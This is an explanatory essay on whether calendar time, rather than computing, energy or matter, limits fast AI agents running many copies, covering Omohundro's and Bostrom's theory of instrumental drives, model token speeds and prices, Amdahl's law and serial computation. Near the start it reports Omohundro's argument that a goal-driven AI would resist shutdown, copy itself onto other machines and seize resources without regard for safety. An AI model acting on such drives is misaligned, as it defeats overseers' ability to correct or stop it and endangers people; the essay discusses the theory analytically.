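# Is wall-clock time the scarce resource for fast, parallel AI agents?

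## What would it mean for time to be scarce for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as writing and running code, ordering supplies, sending messages or directing a laboratory robot. Unlike a human worker, it can think faster when given faster hardware or better software, and its operator can start many copies of it at once. Neither advantage makes a cell divide sooner or a permit arrive earlier. The question is whether such an agent first runs short of calendar time or of the computing power, energy and matter it needs to think and build.

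Much of the theory about what such agents would need goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he imagined a robot whose only purpose was to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These aims follow from the goal without being programmed in, because the robot can't win games while it is off and tends to win more with more hardware. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear under almost any goal, including making money or promoting world peace.

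### The resource nobody can stockpile

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, Omohundro lists the resources he had in mind as space, time, free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work) and matter. He used the same four in an earlier talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), where he described a rational system as a device that converts them into "expected utility", the agent's own score for how well its goal is going, averaged over the outcomes it thinks possible. But when he discusses the drive to acquire resources in that earlier talk, he says only that the systems want more matter, free energy and space. He does not remark on leaving out time, but the omission is correct.

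An agent can stockpile steel, charge batteries and fence off land, but it cannot store time. Free energy is also worth stealing, and Omohundro suggests that a weak system might scramble its supply in a way that only it can undo, so that a stronger attacker would gain nothing by seizing it. Time cannot be seized. An agent that shuts down a rival's machines a year early destroys a year of the rival's work but does not gain an extra year. Cloud companies sell processor-hours, but these are claims on hardware, and a thousand of them may mean one machine for six weeks or a thousand machines for an hour.

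An agent can last longer, use each hour better, or spend its other resources to finish sooner. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues come to much the same view from the engineering side in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*. They count time as one of three basic resources, with energy and input data, and insist that a machine measure it by an external clock instead of its own processor cycles; even idling uses it up. They also name an activity that brings in more of each resource. Work brings in energy, and what they call dreaming brings in time. While the human supervisor is at lunch or in bed, the machine, cut off from the outside world, re-encodes skills it has already learned so that they run faster the next day. So even in their scheme, gaining time means getting things done faster within the same hours.

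### Speed, copies and the clock

*Wall-clock time* is time as measured by a clock in the outside world, regardless of how much thinking happens in that time. The phrase distinguishes it from what computer scientists call "time", which is usually defined as the number of elementary logical operations a computation requires (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). That number is the same whether one processor performs the operations in a year or a large cluster performs them in a morning.

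Suppose a loaf of bread takes twenty minutes to mix and knead, two hours to rise, ten minutes to shape and forty minutes to bake. Its *latency*, the delay between starting something and having its result, is three hours and ten minutes. Ten bakers with ten ovens can make ten loaves in that time. Their *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of wall-clock time, is ten times that of one baker, but the latency of each loaf is the same. The ten bakers correspond to *parallel copies*, instances of an AI that run at the same time on separate pieces of work.

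Now replace them with one baker whose hands and head work fifty times as fast. This baker has a higher *serial speed*, the speed at which one copy gets through steps that must follow one another, so half an hour of handwork takes 36 seconds. The loaf still takes more than two hours and forty minutes, because the yeast and the oven are no faster. Rising and baking are on the loaf's *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which sets a project's shortest possible duration. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, puts a general limit on gains from speeding up only part of a process.

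*Subjective time* is wall-clock time multiplied by the agent's speed relative to a human. An hour at fifty times human speed is fifty subjective hours, so the fast baker waits about 133 subjective hours, or five and a half days, for the dough and the oven. The importance of this wait depends on how much thinking the baker could do in the meantime and whether any of it would help make the bread, not on whether the baker would find the wait tedious.

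A thousand copies of an agent, each running at fifty times human speed, do 50,000 subjective hours of work in one hour of clock time, which is about 24 years of work at forty hours a week. But a line of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last can develop for at most fifty subjective hours in that time.

### What an hour is worth

In the economist's sense, a resource is scarce for an agent if having more of it would help the agent achieve its goal. Scarcity in this sense has little to do with how much of the resource there is. A baker needs air but would pay nothing for more of it, so air is not scarce for the baker. The *shadow price* measures scarcity as how much more of its goal an agent would achieve with one more unit of a limited resource. If V(T, C, E, M) is the most an agent can achieve with T hours, C units of computing, E of energy and M of matter, then the shadow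 price of time is the slope ∂V/∂T, with everything else fixed. If an agent has until Friday to finish a task and will finish on Wednesday, its shadow price of time is zero, however busy it is on Tuesday.

A slope per hour and a slope per joule have different units, so calling time "scarcer" than another resource requires an exchange rate. For computing, that rate is the ratio of ∂V/∂T to ∂V/∂C, which is the amount of computing the agent would give up for one more hour.

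Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational agent divides a resource among its uses so that such slopes are equal. His example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more heart would raise expected utility by more than the same volume of lung, the designer should move room from the lungs to the heart until the two gains are equal. With R for the total room and x for the heart's share, the best division satisfies u′(heart, x) = u′(lungs, R − x) = λ, where u′ is the gain from a little more room and λ is the shadow price of room. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) states the rule for subsystems of any kind and applies it to computation shared among processes and storage shared among memories.

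He states the principle for the several uses of one resource, but the same reasoning covers trades between resources. Suppose ten more processors would save an agent an hour, and the hour is worth more to it than anything else the processors could do. The agent rents them. Each further hour saved takes more processors than the one before, and the agent stops when the last hour is worth only as much as the processors needed to save it. At that point the hour and the processors are equally valuable, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is *the* scarce resource. The question has a clear answer only when the agent can't keep trading processors for time.

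Steunebrink and colleagues observe that a machine can often finish faster by using more energy, or save energy by going slowly, but they give exceptions to this trade-off. A robot swimming through a mixture of cornstarch and water gains nothing by pushing harder, since the mixture stiffens under force. Servomotors have a top speed no matter how much power is available. They add that some deadlines can't be met however much energy the machine uses. In such cases, an extra hour may be very valuable to the agent, but it can't gain one by using more energy.

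The scarce resource can also be something other than time. In *Self-Improving AI*, another talk from 2007, Omohundro estimated what sort of computer could be built using the speculative designs in Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for machines that build things atom by atom. He arrived at ten billion processors in a cubic millimetre, or in a sugar cube with room for cooling, which a tabletop factory could make in a couple of minutes. He said the main limiting factor was power, and he had assumed a supply of one kilowatt. If manufacturing were ever that quick, electricity would run short long before time did.

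### Time in Bostrom's argument and in a formal model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's drives into the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he lists time first among the "basic resources" that an agent with mature technology could process to serve almost any goal, though it is hard to see what processing time would consist of. More plausibly, he also treats time as something an agent can gain by using other resources, since extra computing could run a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, at greater speed and for a longer duration.

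In a footnote about spacefaring probes that build copies of themselves, Bostrom also considers an impatient agent, which multiplies the value of a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it must wait. A probe that uses resources worth c, leaves at step t and soon brings in resources worth r has a present value of about γᵗ(r − c). The discount shrinks r and c equally, so if a probe is worth sending today, one is still worth sending in a hundred million years, and expansion never stops being worthwhile. Bostrom doesn't mention it, but the formula also implies that a probe is worth more if it leaves earlier, so impatience gives the agent a reason to spend resources on speed even where it doesn't change what the agent sets out to do.

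*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the theory a mathematical form in which time only numbers the steps. The universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each, which may use up or produce resources. The agent ends the sequence by choosing an action called HALT, and the value of the history is the value of the final state. The agent chooses the feasible sequence with the most valuable final state. The model has no limit on the number of steps, and taking another step does not in itself use resources or reduce the value of the outcome.

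From this they prove that an agent will exploit a region it cares nothing about whenever doing so returns at least as many resources as it uses and those resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere. They mention solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later, but the length of the delay doesn't affect the plan's value.

Their worked example, the Bit Universe, shows how much the result depends on steps being free. Each region is a string of bits. In any step, the agent may burn one bit per region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit. It may also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit elsewhere. Its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end. Suppose the agent halts with unburnt bits in a region it is indifferent to and a 0 in a region it values. Halting was a mistake, because it could have burnt one of those bits and used the energy to turn the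 0 into a 1. The agent therefore burns almost every bit in the region it is indifferent to. If each step reduces utility even slightly, this argument fails for every 0 whose weight is less than the utility lost in the extra steps.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognize that their model omits speed. They suggest a patch, which they call "somewhat ad hoc", in which the agent's actions take effect only every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. The patch would not do much by itself, because an agent whose turns are unlimited and use no resources can take a hundred times as many and reach the same final state, unless the world decays while it waits.

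### A bottleneck is not a deadline

People who say that time will be scarce for a fast AI often conflate two claims. The first is that time is a bottleneck, because some steps can't be sped up and they limit how quickly a project can go. The second is that the agent loses something by finishing late, because it has a deadline or is impatient. The Bit Universe has a bottleneck but no deadline. The agent can work in every region at once, but it can burn only one bit per region per step, so burning a region of a million bits takes at least a million steps. The agent has all the steps it needs, so an extra one is worth nothing to it. If it had to halt after half a million steps, each additional step could be valuable.

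The same is true in a kitchen. If nobody is waiting for the bread, the dough can rise all afternoon and nothing is lost. If a hundred sandwiches are due at seven, more cooks can meet the deadline, so the shortage is of cooks. But if a loaf is due at seven and nobody has started it by five, the shortage is of time, because more cooks can't make the dough rise faster.

Time is the scarce resource for an AI agent only when finishing late sets back its goal and no other resource would shorten the wait. The value of taking an hour off a step is m × d, where m is how much sooner the whole project finishes as a result and d is how much of its goal the agent loses for each hour of lateness. m is zero if the step is off the critical path, and d is zero if the agent is in no hurry. Bostrom describes an agent that comes close to having no hurry. Its goal is to make 32 paperclips, and after making them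 it keeps testing whether it really has. Even when m and d are both positive, an agent that could save the hour by using more processors or electricity is short of those as much as of time.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a human example of a bottleneck combined with a deadline in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*. He wrote that by the time a driver has reacted and stopped the car, it may already have hit a wall. The driver's slow reactions are the bottleneck, and they matter because the car must stop before it reaches the wall. On an empty airfield, the same reactions would do no harm because there would be no such deadline.

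It is less obvious what would limit an AI agent's time. Omohundro (2013) argues that such systems would want resources sooner so that they can use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Longer use matters if the agent expects to stop operating some day, which depends on its *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that someone shuts it down, replaces it or defeats it. If the agent has competitors, starting late is also a risk, and Bostrom notes that a late starter may find every reachable resource taken.

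One view is that a fast agent with many copies runs short of wall-clock time first, because experiments, construction and human replies won't speed up to match it, and because delay exposes it to being shut down or overtaken by a rival. Another view is that computing power, energy and matter run out first, and that an agent nobody threatens can wait for slower processes to finish.

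## How fast can an AI agent think, and what does more speed cost?

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more of it. The model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Both an agent's reasoning and its answers consist of tokens, so to a first approximation, an agent thinks as fast as its model generates tokens.

### One token after another

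As *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains, a language model generates one token at a time. It processes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The 200th token depends on the 199th, so a second copy of the model can't start on the 200th before the 199th is picked, except by guessing the 199th.

Producing each token also takes a chain of steps. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of stored numbers, called *weights*, then passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and produces one token.

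If a model needs t₀ seconds to process a prompt and d seconds to generate each of n new tokens, the reply takes t₀ + nd seconds. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go* gives an example in which the prompt takes 37 milliseconds and each of 1,024 new tokens takes 12.75 milliseconds, for a total of about 13 seconds. The prompt takes little time because all its tokens already exist, so the model can process them together.

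*How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) suggests how small d could be. It estimates that a cluster of A100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, would need four or five microseconds for each matrix multiplication. A large model of the time had 160 of these in sequence, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, whereas a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word.

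In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) arrived at a similar delay by a different method. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, and the brain's synapses fire at most about a hundred times a second. Erdil argues that people are wrong to conclude from this that AI thinks millions of times faster than we do, because a chip can't do anything useful in one tick. An A100 takes about 30 ticks to reach its nearest memory, and at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply two matrices, however small. A typical large model had about 100 layers with two multiplications each, so each token took at least 200 × 4.5 microseconds, or 0.9 milliseconds, which limits the model to roughly 1,100 tokens a second.

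Erdil's own estimate was only 50 tokens a second because it assumes that the chip is kept busy. Each multiplication then has to be large enough to take about 100 microseconds, and the 200 multiplications needed for each token take 20 milliseconds. A multiplication small enough to finish in 4.5 microseconds leaves most of the chip idle. On these figures, accepting that waste lets the same hardware generate text about 22 times faster.

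### Speeds in 2026

The speed of ordinary service is still close to Erdil's lower number. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports 71 tokens a second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The same firm's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 62 for the model Anthropic released that month.

Specialised chips run AI models much faster than conventional ones. A conventional AI chip keeps a model's weights in separate memory and must fetch them again for every forward pass, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras (2026), a chipmaker, makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer and stores the weights beside its 900,000 cores. It splits a large model's layers across several wafers, and every token passes from one wafer to the next. In August 2026 the company was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way at up to 750 tokens a second, which is up to fourteen times the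 standard speed according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, which is 23 times the median provider's speed.

These speeds are close to the ceiling of 1,100, but that ceiling applies to the A100. Cerebras already serves some open models at thousands of tokens a second. Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought. One commenter on Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in a model its own circuit, which he thought could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a single chip of that kind would be more than a kilometre across, so even light would take microseconds to cross it. The commenter then suggested using thousands of smaller chips with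 optical links. Nobody has built anything like this, and very fast computing also takes extra energy.

### Why speed costs more

To generate one token for one customer, a chip reads all the model's weights from memory and does very little arithmetic with each. If it serves fifty customers in the same pass, it reads the weights once and generates fifty tokens. But the chip must also read a separate stored record of each customer's conversation, as imec's *What is your GPU* describes. Adding customers to a pass raises throughput and lowers the cost per customer, but it also raises latency because the extra reading makes each pass take longer.

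A provider can also speed up a forward pass by splitting each multiplication among more chips. Steinhardt calculates that letting the chips' utilisation fall by a factor of k cuts the time for a pass by a factor of k². Running chips at half their efficiency therefore doubles the chip time needed per token, but the token arrives in a quarter of the time. This relationship holds until fixed delays make up most of the time for a pass. Chips that share a layer must exchange results before the next layer can begin, and with more chips the exchange takes longer while each chip has less to do. According to Cerebras, adding hardware past some point makes the model slower.

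Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that latency falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only about halve it.

### What customers pay to save an hour

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds, so its prices are a rough guide to what time is worth. The prices below are for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in late 2026, and come from *Flagship models*. The 24-hour target for batch work comes from OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, and the speed of the fast service comes from its *Fast mode*.

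| Service | When the work is done | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Within about 24 hours | $20 |
| Background, long window | Within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background, short window | Within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | Starts at once | $40 |
| Fast | Starts at once, up to 2.5 times standard speed | $80 |
| Ultrafast | Starts at once, the fastest service | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

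A customer who agrees to wait up to two hours saves $12 per million tokens, or $6 for each hour of possible delay. Agreeing to wait up to six more hours saves another $4, or about 67 cents an hour, and the last sixteen hours save 25 cents an hour. Most of the discount comes from the first two hours, presumably because even a short window lets OpenAI run the work when demand is low.

These discounts are only useful for work that can run in parallel. A thousand documents can go into one batch and come back the next day. An agent that must see each result before choosing its next step would wait up to a day per step, so a forty-step debugging job could take forty days.

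The fast services are the ones that reduce the time a chain of thought takes. Suppose GPT-6 Astra, the model from September, has to generate a million tokens in sequence. At 71 tokens a second, that takes 3.9 hours and costs $50 at the standard rate. Fast mode costs $100 for the same tokens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* describes it as about twice as fast, which would save nearly two hours at an extra cost of about $26 per hour saved. The cost per hour saved may be higher, because Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* shows a median of only 84 tokens a second on the company's live traffic. If that is typical, the customer saves 36 minutes, at a rate of $83 per hour saved. This comparison is rough because the speeds of 71 and 84 tokens a second come from different traffic.

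Anthropic's version is cheaper. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second, with a fast mode about 2.5 times quicker. Fast output costs $50 per million tokens, twice the standard rate, so a million tokens arrive 3.2 hours sooner for an extra $25, or about $8 per hour saved. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that when Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for the same speedup. At Opus 5's speeds, that premium would have come to about $40 per hour saved.

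OpenAI's Ultrafast price is harder to judge because the fourteen-fold speedup is for an older model. If GPT-6.2 Astra sped up as much, from 54 to 750 tokens a second, each hour saved would cost about $17 now and $42 from March. All these figures exclude input tokens, which also cost more in the fast modes. Agents use many input tokens because they reprocess their growing notes at every step.

A customer who buys the fast service values an hour at the premium or more, and one who doesn't values it at less, so the price gives only a bound on what an hour is worth to each. Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends the service for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks "where speed matters less". OpenAI's examples for Ultrafast include engineers fixing an outage and shoppers who might give up before they buy. A person is waiting in nearly all of these uses of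 fast service, so the premium mostly measures human impatience and is weak evidence about how an agent with its own goals would value time.

It shows that an agent can use more computing power to think faster at fairly low cost, until it is on the fastest service available. After that, more money can pay for more copies of the agent but can't make each copy think faster.

### Is fifty times human speed realistic?

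Discussions of fast AI often assume a speed of fifty times human, for example in thought experiments about a research company staffed by such agents. Whether that is realistic depends on whether the agent is compared with a person reading or typing. Epoch AI gives human reading speed as 10 tokens a second, so GPT-6 Astra's 71 tokens a second is seven times as fast, and fifty times would take 500. In the discussion below his post, Erdil put a quick typist at one word a second and a model generating 50 tokens a second at about 20 words a second, so GPT-6 Astra writes 28 times as fast as a person types. Ordinary service therefore falls short of fifty times human speed by both measures, while a model at 750 tokens a second reaches 75 times reading speed and 300 times typing speed.

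But reading and typing speeds don't measure how fast a person thinks. Another commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil objected that smaller, worse models generate tokens faster, and that by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A third commenter suggested timing only tasks that both a person and a model can finish, and estimated that on those tasks the models of 2024 were ten to a hundred times as fast as humans.

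Timing whole tasks is the better test, and it makes current agents look slower. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer at its highest reasoning setting. In that time it could generate about 15,000 tokens, which would take a person 25 minutes to read. If a person can answer the question in ten minutes, the agent is less than three times as fast, however quickly it generates tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulations of computer use in which the model needs about 40 minutes per task. It would be fifty times as fast as a person only if those tasks took a person 33 hours. Most tasks done with a mouse and keyboard seem unlikely to take that long.

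However, an agent can also work longer hours than a person. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops gains a factor of 4.2. An agent only twelve times as fast as a person would get through about fifty working weeks in one calendar week. Some people may mean this by "fifty times human speed", but the agent's serial speed is still only twelve times a person's. The extra hours help with a month-long project, but not with a problem that has to be solved by this evening.

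Besides generating tokens, agents spend time running tests, loading web pages and waiting for other programs to respond. When Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks such as legal and financial documents, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, although it can generate tokens up to fourteen times as fast. At that rate, a task that takes the standard version an hour would take just under eleven minutes. If the full fourteen-fold gain applied throughout, token generation would fall from about 53 minutes to less than four. The other work would still take about seven minutes, which is most of the remaining time. Even a model that generated tokens instantly would then finish less than nine times as fast as the standard one. The gain was 6.9-fold on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that involves less of this other work.

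Failed attempts take time too. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, found that GPT-6 Astra finished a typical coding run 43% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol but solved 63% of the tasks, compared with Sol's 77%. If 43% faster means 43% less time, and each model retries until it succeeds, Astra's saving per solved task falls to about 31%. This overstates the saving, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, and because somebody has to notice the failure before the model can retry.

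## Which work cannot be shared out among copies?

Even when an agent runs on the fastest service available, its operator can start more copies of it. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work the copies can do at the same time.

### Amdahl's law and the longest chain

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967. Take a job that lasts one hour on one processor, and let p be the fraction of it that divides cleanly among several. With N processors, that fraction takes p/N of an hour, while the rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speedup S is the old duration divided by the new one:

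S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a job that is 80% divisible. Four processors finish it 2.5 times as fast as one. Sixteen would finish it four times as fast, but no number of processors could finish it more than five times as fast, because the indivisible fifth doesn't get any faster. If the whole job takes one processor an hour, that fifth still takes twelve minutes.

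Amdahl's law treats everything outside p as a single block. A planner who knows the individual steps, and which of them need the results of others, can be more precise. Let W be the total work, in hours for one processor, and L the length of the critical path. The duration T on N processors then has two lower limits:

T ≥ W/N and T ≥ L

Suppose a job would take one processor W hours, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes L hours. N processors need at least W/N hours to finish the job, and no number of them can finish it in less than L hours. In the 1960s the mathematician Ronald Graham proved that the job takes at most W/N + L hours if no processor sits idle while a step is ready for it and handing over work takes no time.

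Suppose a job has 1,000 hours of work and a critical path of 50 hours. Twenty copies would finish it in 50 to 100 hours, and a thousand copies would finish it in 50 to 51. The first 20 copies save at least 900 hours, and the next 980 save at most 50. The ratio of total work to critical path, W/L, is 20 here, and it is a rough guide to how many copies are worth using if the aim is to finish soon.

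### A hundred-day project

Suppose a project takes one person 100 days. Seventy of them go on thinking that divides cleanly, such as reading a thousand documents, and twenty on serial thinking, in which each step builds on the last. For the other ten days the person waits for deliveries, test results or replies. If none of this overlaps, N copies running at s times human speed need

T = 70/(N × s) + 20/s + 10 days

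| Copies | Speed | Divisible thinking | Serial thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 70 days | 20 days | 10 days | 100 days |
| 100 | Human | 17 hours | 20 days | 10 days | 30.7 days |
| 1 | 50 times human | 34 hours | 9.6 hours | 10 days | 11.8 days |
| 100 | 50 times human | 20 minutes | 9.6 hours | 10 days | 10.4 days |
| 100 | 100 times human | 10 minutes | 4.8 hours | 10 days | 10.2 days |
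| 100 | 50 times human | 20 minutes | 9.6 hours | 5 days | 5.4 days |

With 100 copies working at 50 times human speed, the project takes about 10.4 days, and 96% of that is waiting. Doubling the number of copies saves ten minutes, doubling their speed saves 0.2 days, and halving the waits saves five days.

Speed helps more than copies in this example because it also shortens the serial thinking. A hundred copies at human speed take a month, while a single copy at fifty times human speed finishes in 11.8 days. Adding 99 more copies at that speed saves less than a day and a half.

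The formula also shows how much sooner the project would finish if the agent dropped one human-day of work from the plan. It would finish 17 seconds sooner if that work was divisible thinking, 29 minutes sooner if it was serial thinking, and a full day sooner if it was waiting. These are the values of m in m × d, which measures how much taking time off a step is worth. An agent could do up to fifty subjective days of extra serial thinking to avoid a one-day wait and still finish no later.

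The ten days of waiting are an assumption, but any wait longer than ten hours would fill more than half the schedule, because all the thinking together takes about ten hours at this speed. It matters more whether the waits have to follow one another. If the ten days are ten one-day tests that don't depend on each other's results, the agent can start them all at once and finish the project in 1.4 days. It can't do this if a person must approve each stage before the next begins.

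### Doing a bigger job instead

In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, published a reply to Amdahl. He and his colleagues had run three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors and measured speedups of more than 1,000, which many people thought Amdahl's law ruled out. Gustafson argued that scientists who get more processors usually run a bigger job, such as a simulation with a finer grid, rather than the same job faster. The bigger job has more divisible work but hardly any more serial work.

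If p now stands for the divisible share of the time on the parallel machine, one processor would need (1 − p) + pN times as long for the same job, so

S = (1 − p) + pN

With 100 processors and a serial share of 10%, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 90.1 and Amdahl's gives 9.2. The formulas don't conflict, because Gustafson's 10% is a share of the running time on 100 processors, while Amdahl's is a share of the running time on one. A job that is 10% serial by Gustafson's measure is only about 0.1% serial by Amdahl's.

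The hundred-day project can grow in the same way. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 documents instead of 1,000, which raises the divisible thinking from 70 days to 7,000. A hundred copies at fifty times human speed finish that thinking in 1.4 days, and the whole project takes 11.8 days. One person would need more than nineteen years, so the speedup is nearly 600, compared with less than ten for the original project. But the waiting still takes ten days, and the larger project doesn't help an agent that only needed the original one.

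OpenAI's work in mathematics fits Gustafson's description well. On 6 October 2026 the company released solutions to 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of computing for each one solved. At three hours per attempt, trying them all one at a time would take 500 days. No attempt needs the result of another, so with enough hardware the company could run all of them in an afternoon, though no single proof would arrive sooner.

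An agent may not always have more useful work to run in parallel. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a limit on how fast research can go, no matter how many researchers work at once.

### Problems that may have no shortcut

Sometimes a long chain of steps comes from the method rather than the problem. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 additions in a row. Half a million processors can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds with the same total number of additions. Complexity theorists, who study how much computing different problems require, investigate whether some problems allow no such rearrangement.

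The theory begins with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NC. P contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains those that parallel processors can solve much faster. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines this as polylogarithmic time on a polynomial number of processors, where polylogarithmic means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so an algorithm whose time grows as the square of the logarithm would take roughly 400 steps.

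Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Nobody knows whether P contains anything else. The leading candidate is the circuit value problem. A circuit is a list of gates, and each gate is either a fixed 0 or 1 or combines the values of earlier gates using AND, OR or NOT. The problem is to determine whether the last gate's value is 1. One processor can do this in a single pass down the list, but in the worst case each gate may depend on the value of the one just before it.

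This problem is *P-complete*, meaning that it belongs to P and every other problem in P translates easily into it. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most theorists believe that no such method exists and that P is larger than NC, but they haven't proved it.

The question was still open in late 2026, although AI models had by then settled several famous problems in complexity theory. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Aaronson pointed out that the release did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, or even of some statements about the limits of computation that look easier to prove.

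Theorists are also still finding parallel methods for problems that seemed to lack them. *Deterministic NC Quadratic Root Counting in Characteristic Two* (2026) cites a recent proof that bipartite matching is in NC. Bipartite matching means pairing, say, workers with jobs they can do so that nobody is left over. The fast parallel methods for it had relied on random choices since the 1980s.

More processors can speed up even a P-complete problem. Suppose a circuit has a million gates in a thousand layers, and each gate needs only values from the layer before. A thousand processors can evaluate a whole layer at once and finish in a thousand steps instead of a million. If theorists are right, no general method can reduce the number of layers to a handful.

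### Simulations and time locks

Many P-complete problems involve predicting a system that changes step by step. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state based on its neighbours' states. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) deals with a very simple one, in which each cell takes the state of the majority around it. If P is larger than NC, no parallel method can quickly compute the state of every such grid after many steps.

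Weather forecasting has a similar structure. A forecaster can divide the map among thousands of processors, but the computer has to work out Tuesday morning's weather before Tuesday afternoon's. More processors allow a more detailed map or more alternative forecasts, but they do much less to shorten the time it takes to compute these steps in order.

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used a chain of this kind to make a time-lock puzzle, which protects a message with a number that takes a predictable amount of time to find. The solver starts with 2 and squares it over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Whoever set the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to skip to the end. Nobody else knows a way to get the last result without computing all the earlier ones.

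In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years even allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop computer. Another team needed only about two months, using a special chip it had programmed for the task. Fabrot could have saved years with a faster machine, but no time with a thousand more desktops. Here too, the difficulty is only conjectured. Someone may find a parallel shortcut for repeated squaring, and anyone who finds the two primes can skip the chain of squarings.

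### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many tasks people want AI to do cannot be shared out among copies. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once. In a hard puzzle, each square depends on others, so extra solvers may not help, even if the puzzle takes as much total work as many easy ones.

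"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a class that contains the same problems as NC. It proposes that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. For moving bodies, the paper relies on an old result that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can imitate any computer, so a quick way to predict every arrangement of balls would also be a quick way to predict every computation. All of this depends on the paper's stated assumption that P is larger than TC.

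If they are right, more hardware can't make up for an agent's lack of serial speed. One forward pass of a language model goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is, so it can't solve long instances of an inherently serial problem. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can, because each new token adds another forward pass. Liu and colleagues note that a wider network can sometimes do the same job with fewer layers, but the width it needs may grow exponentially, in which case an agent that tried to save time this way would soon run out of computing power.

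They also give two reasons not to read too much into the hypothesis. First, it concerns the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most cases in practice. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough and may need far fewer sequential steps.

In mathematics, which is on their list, practice can be far from the worst case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. They took 88 hours, according to *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an article from ERR Novaator, part of Estonia's public broadcaster.

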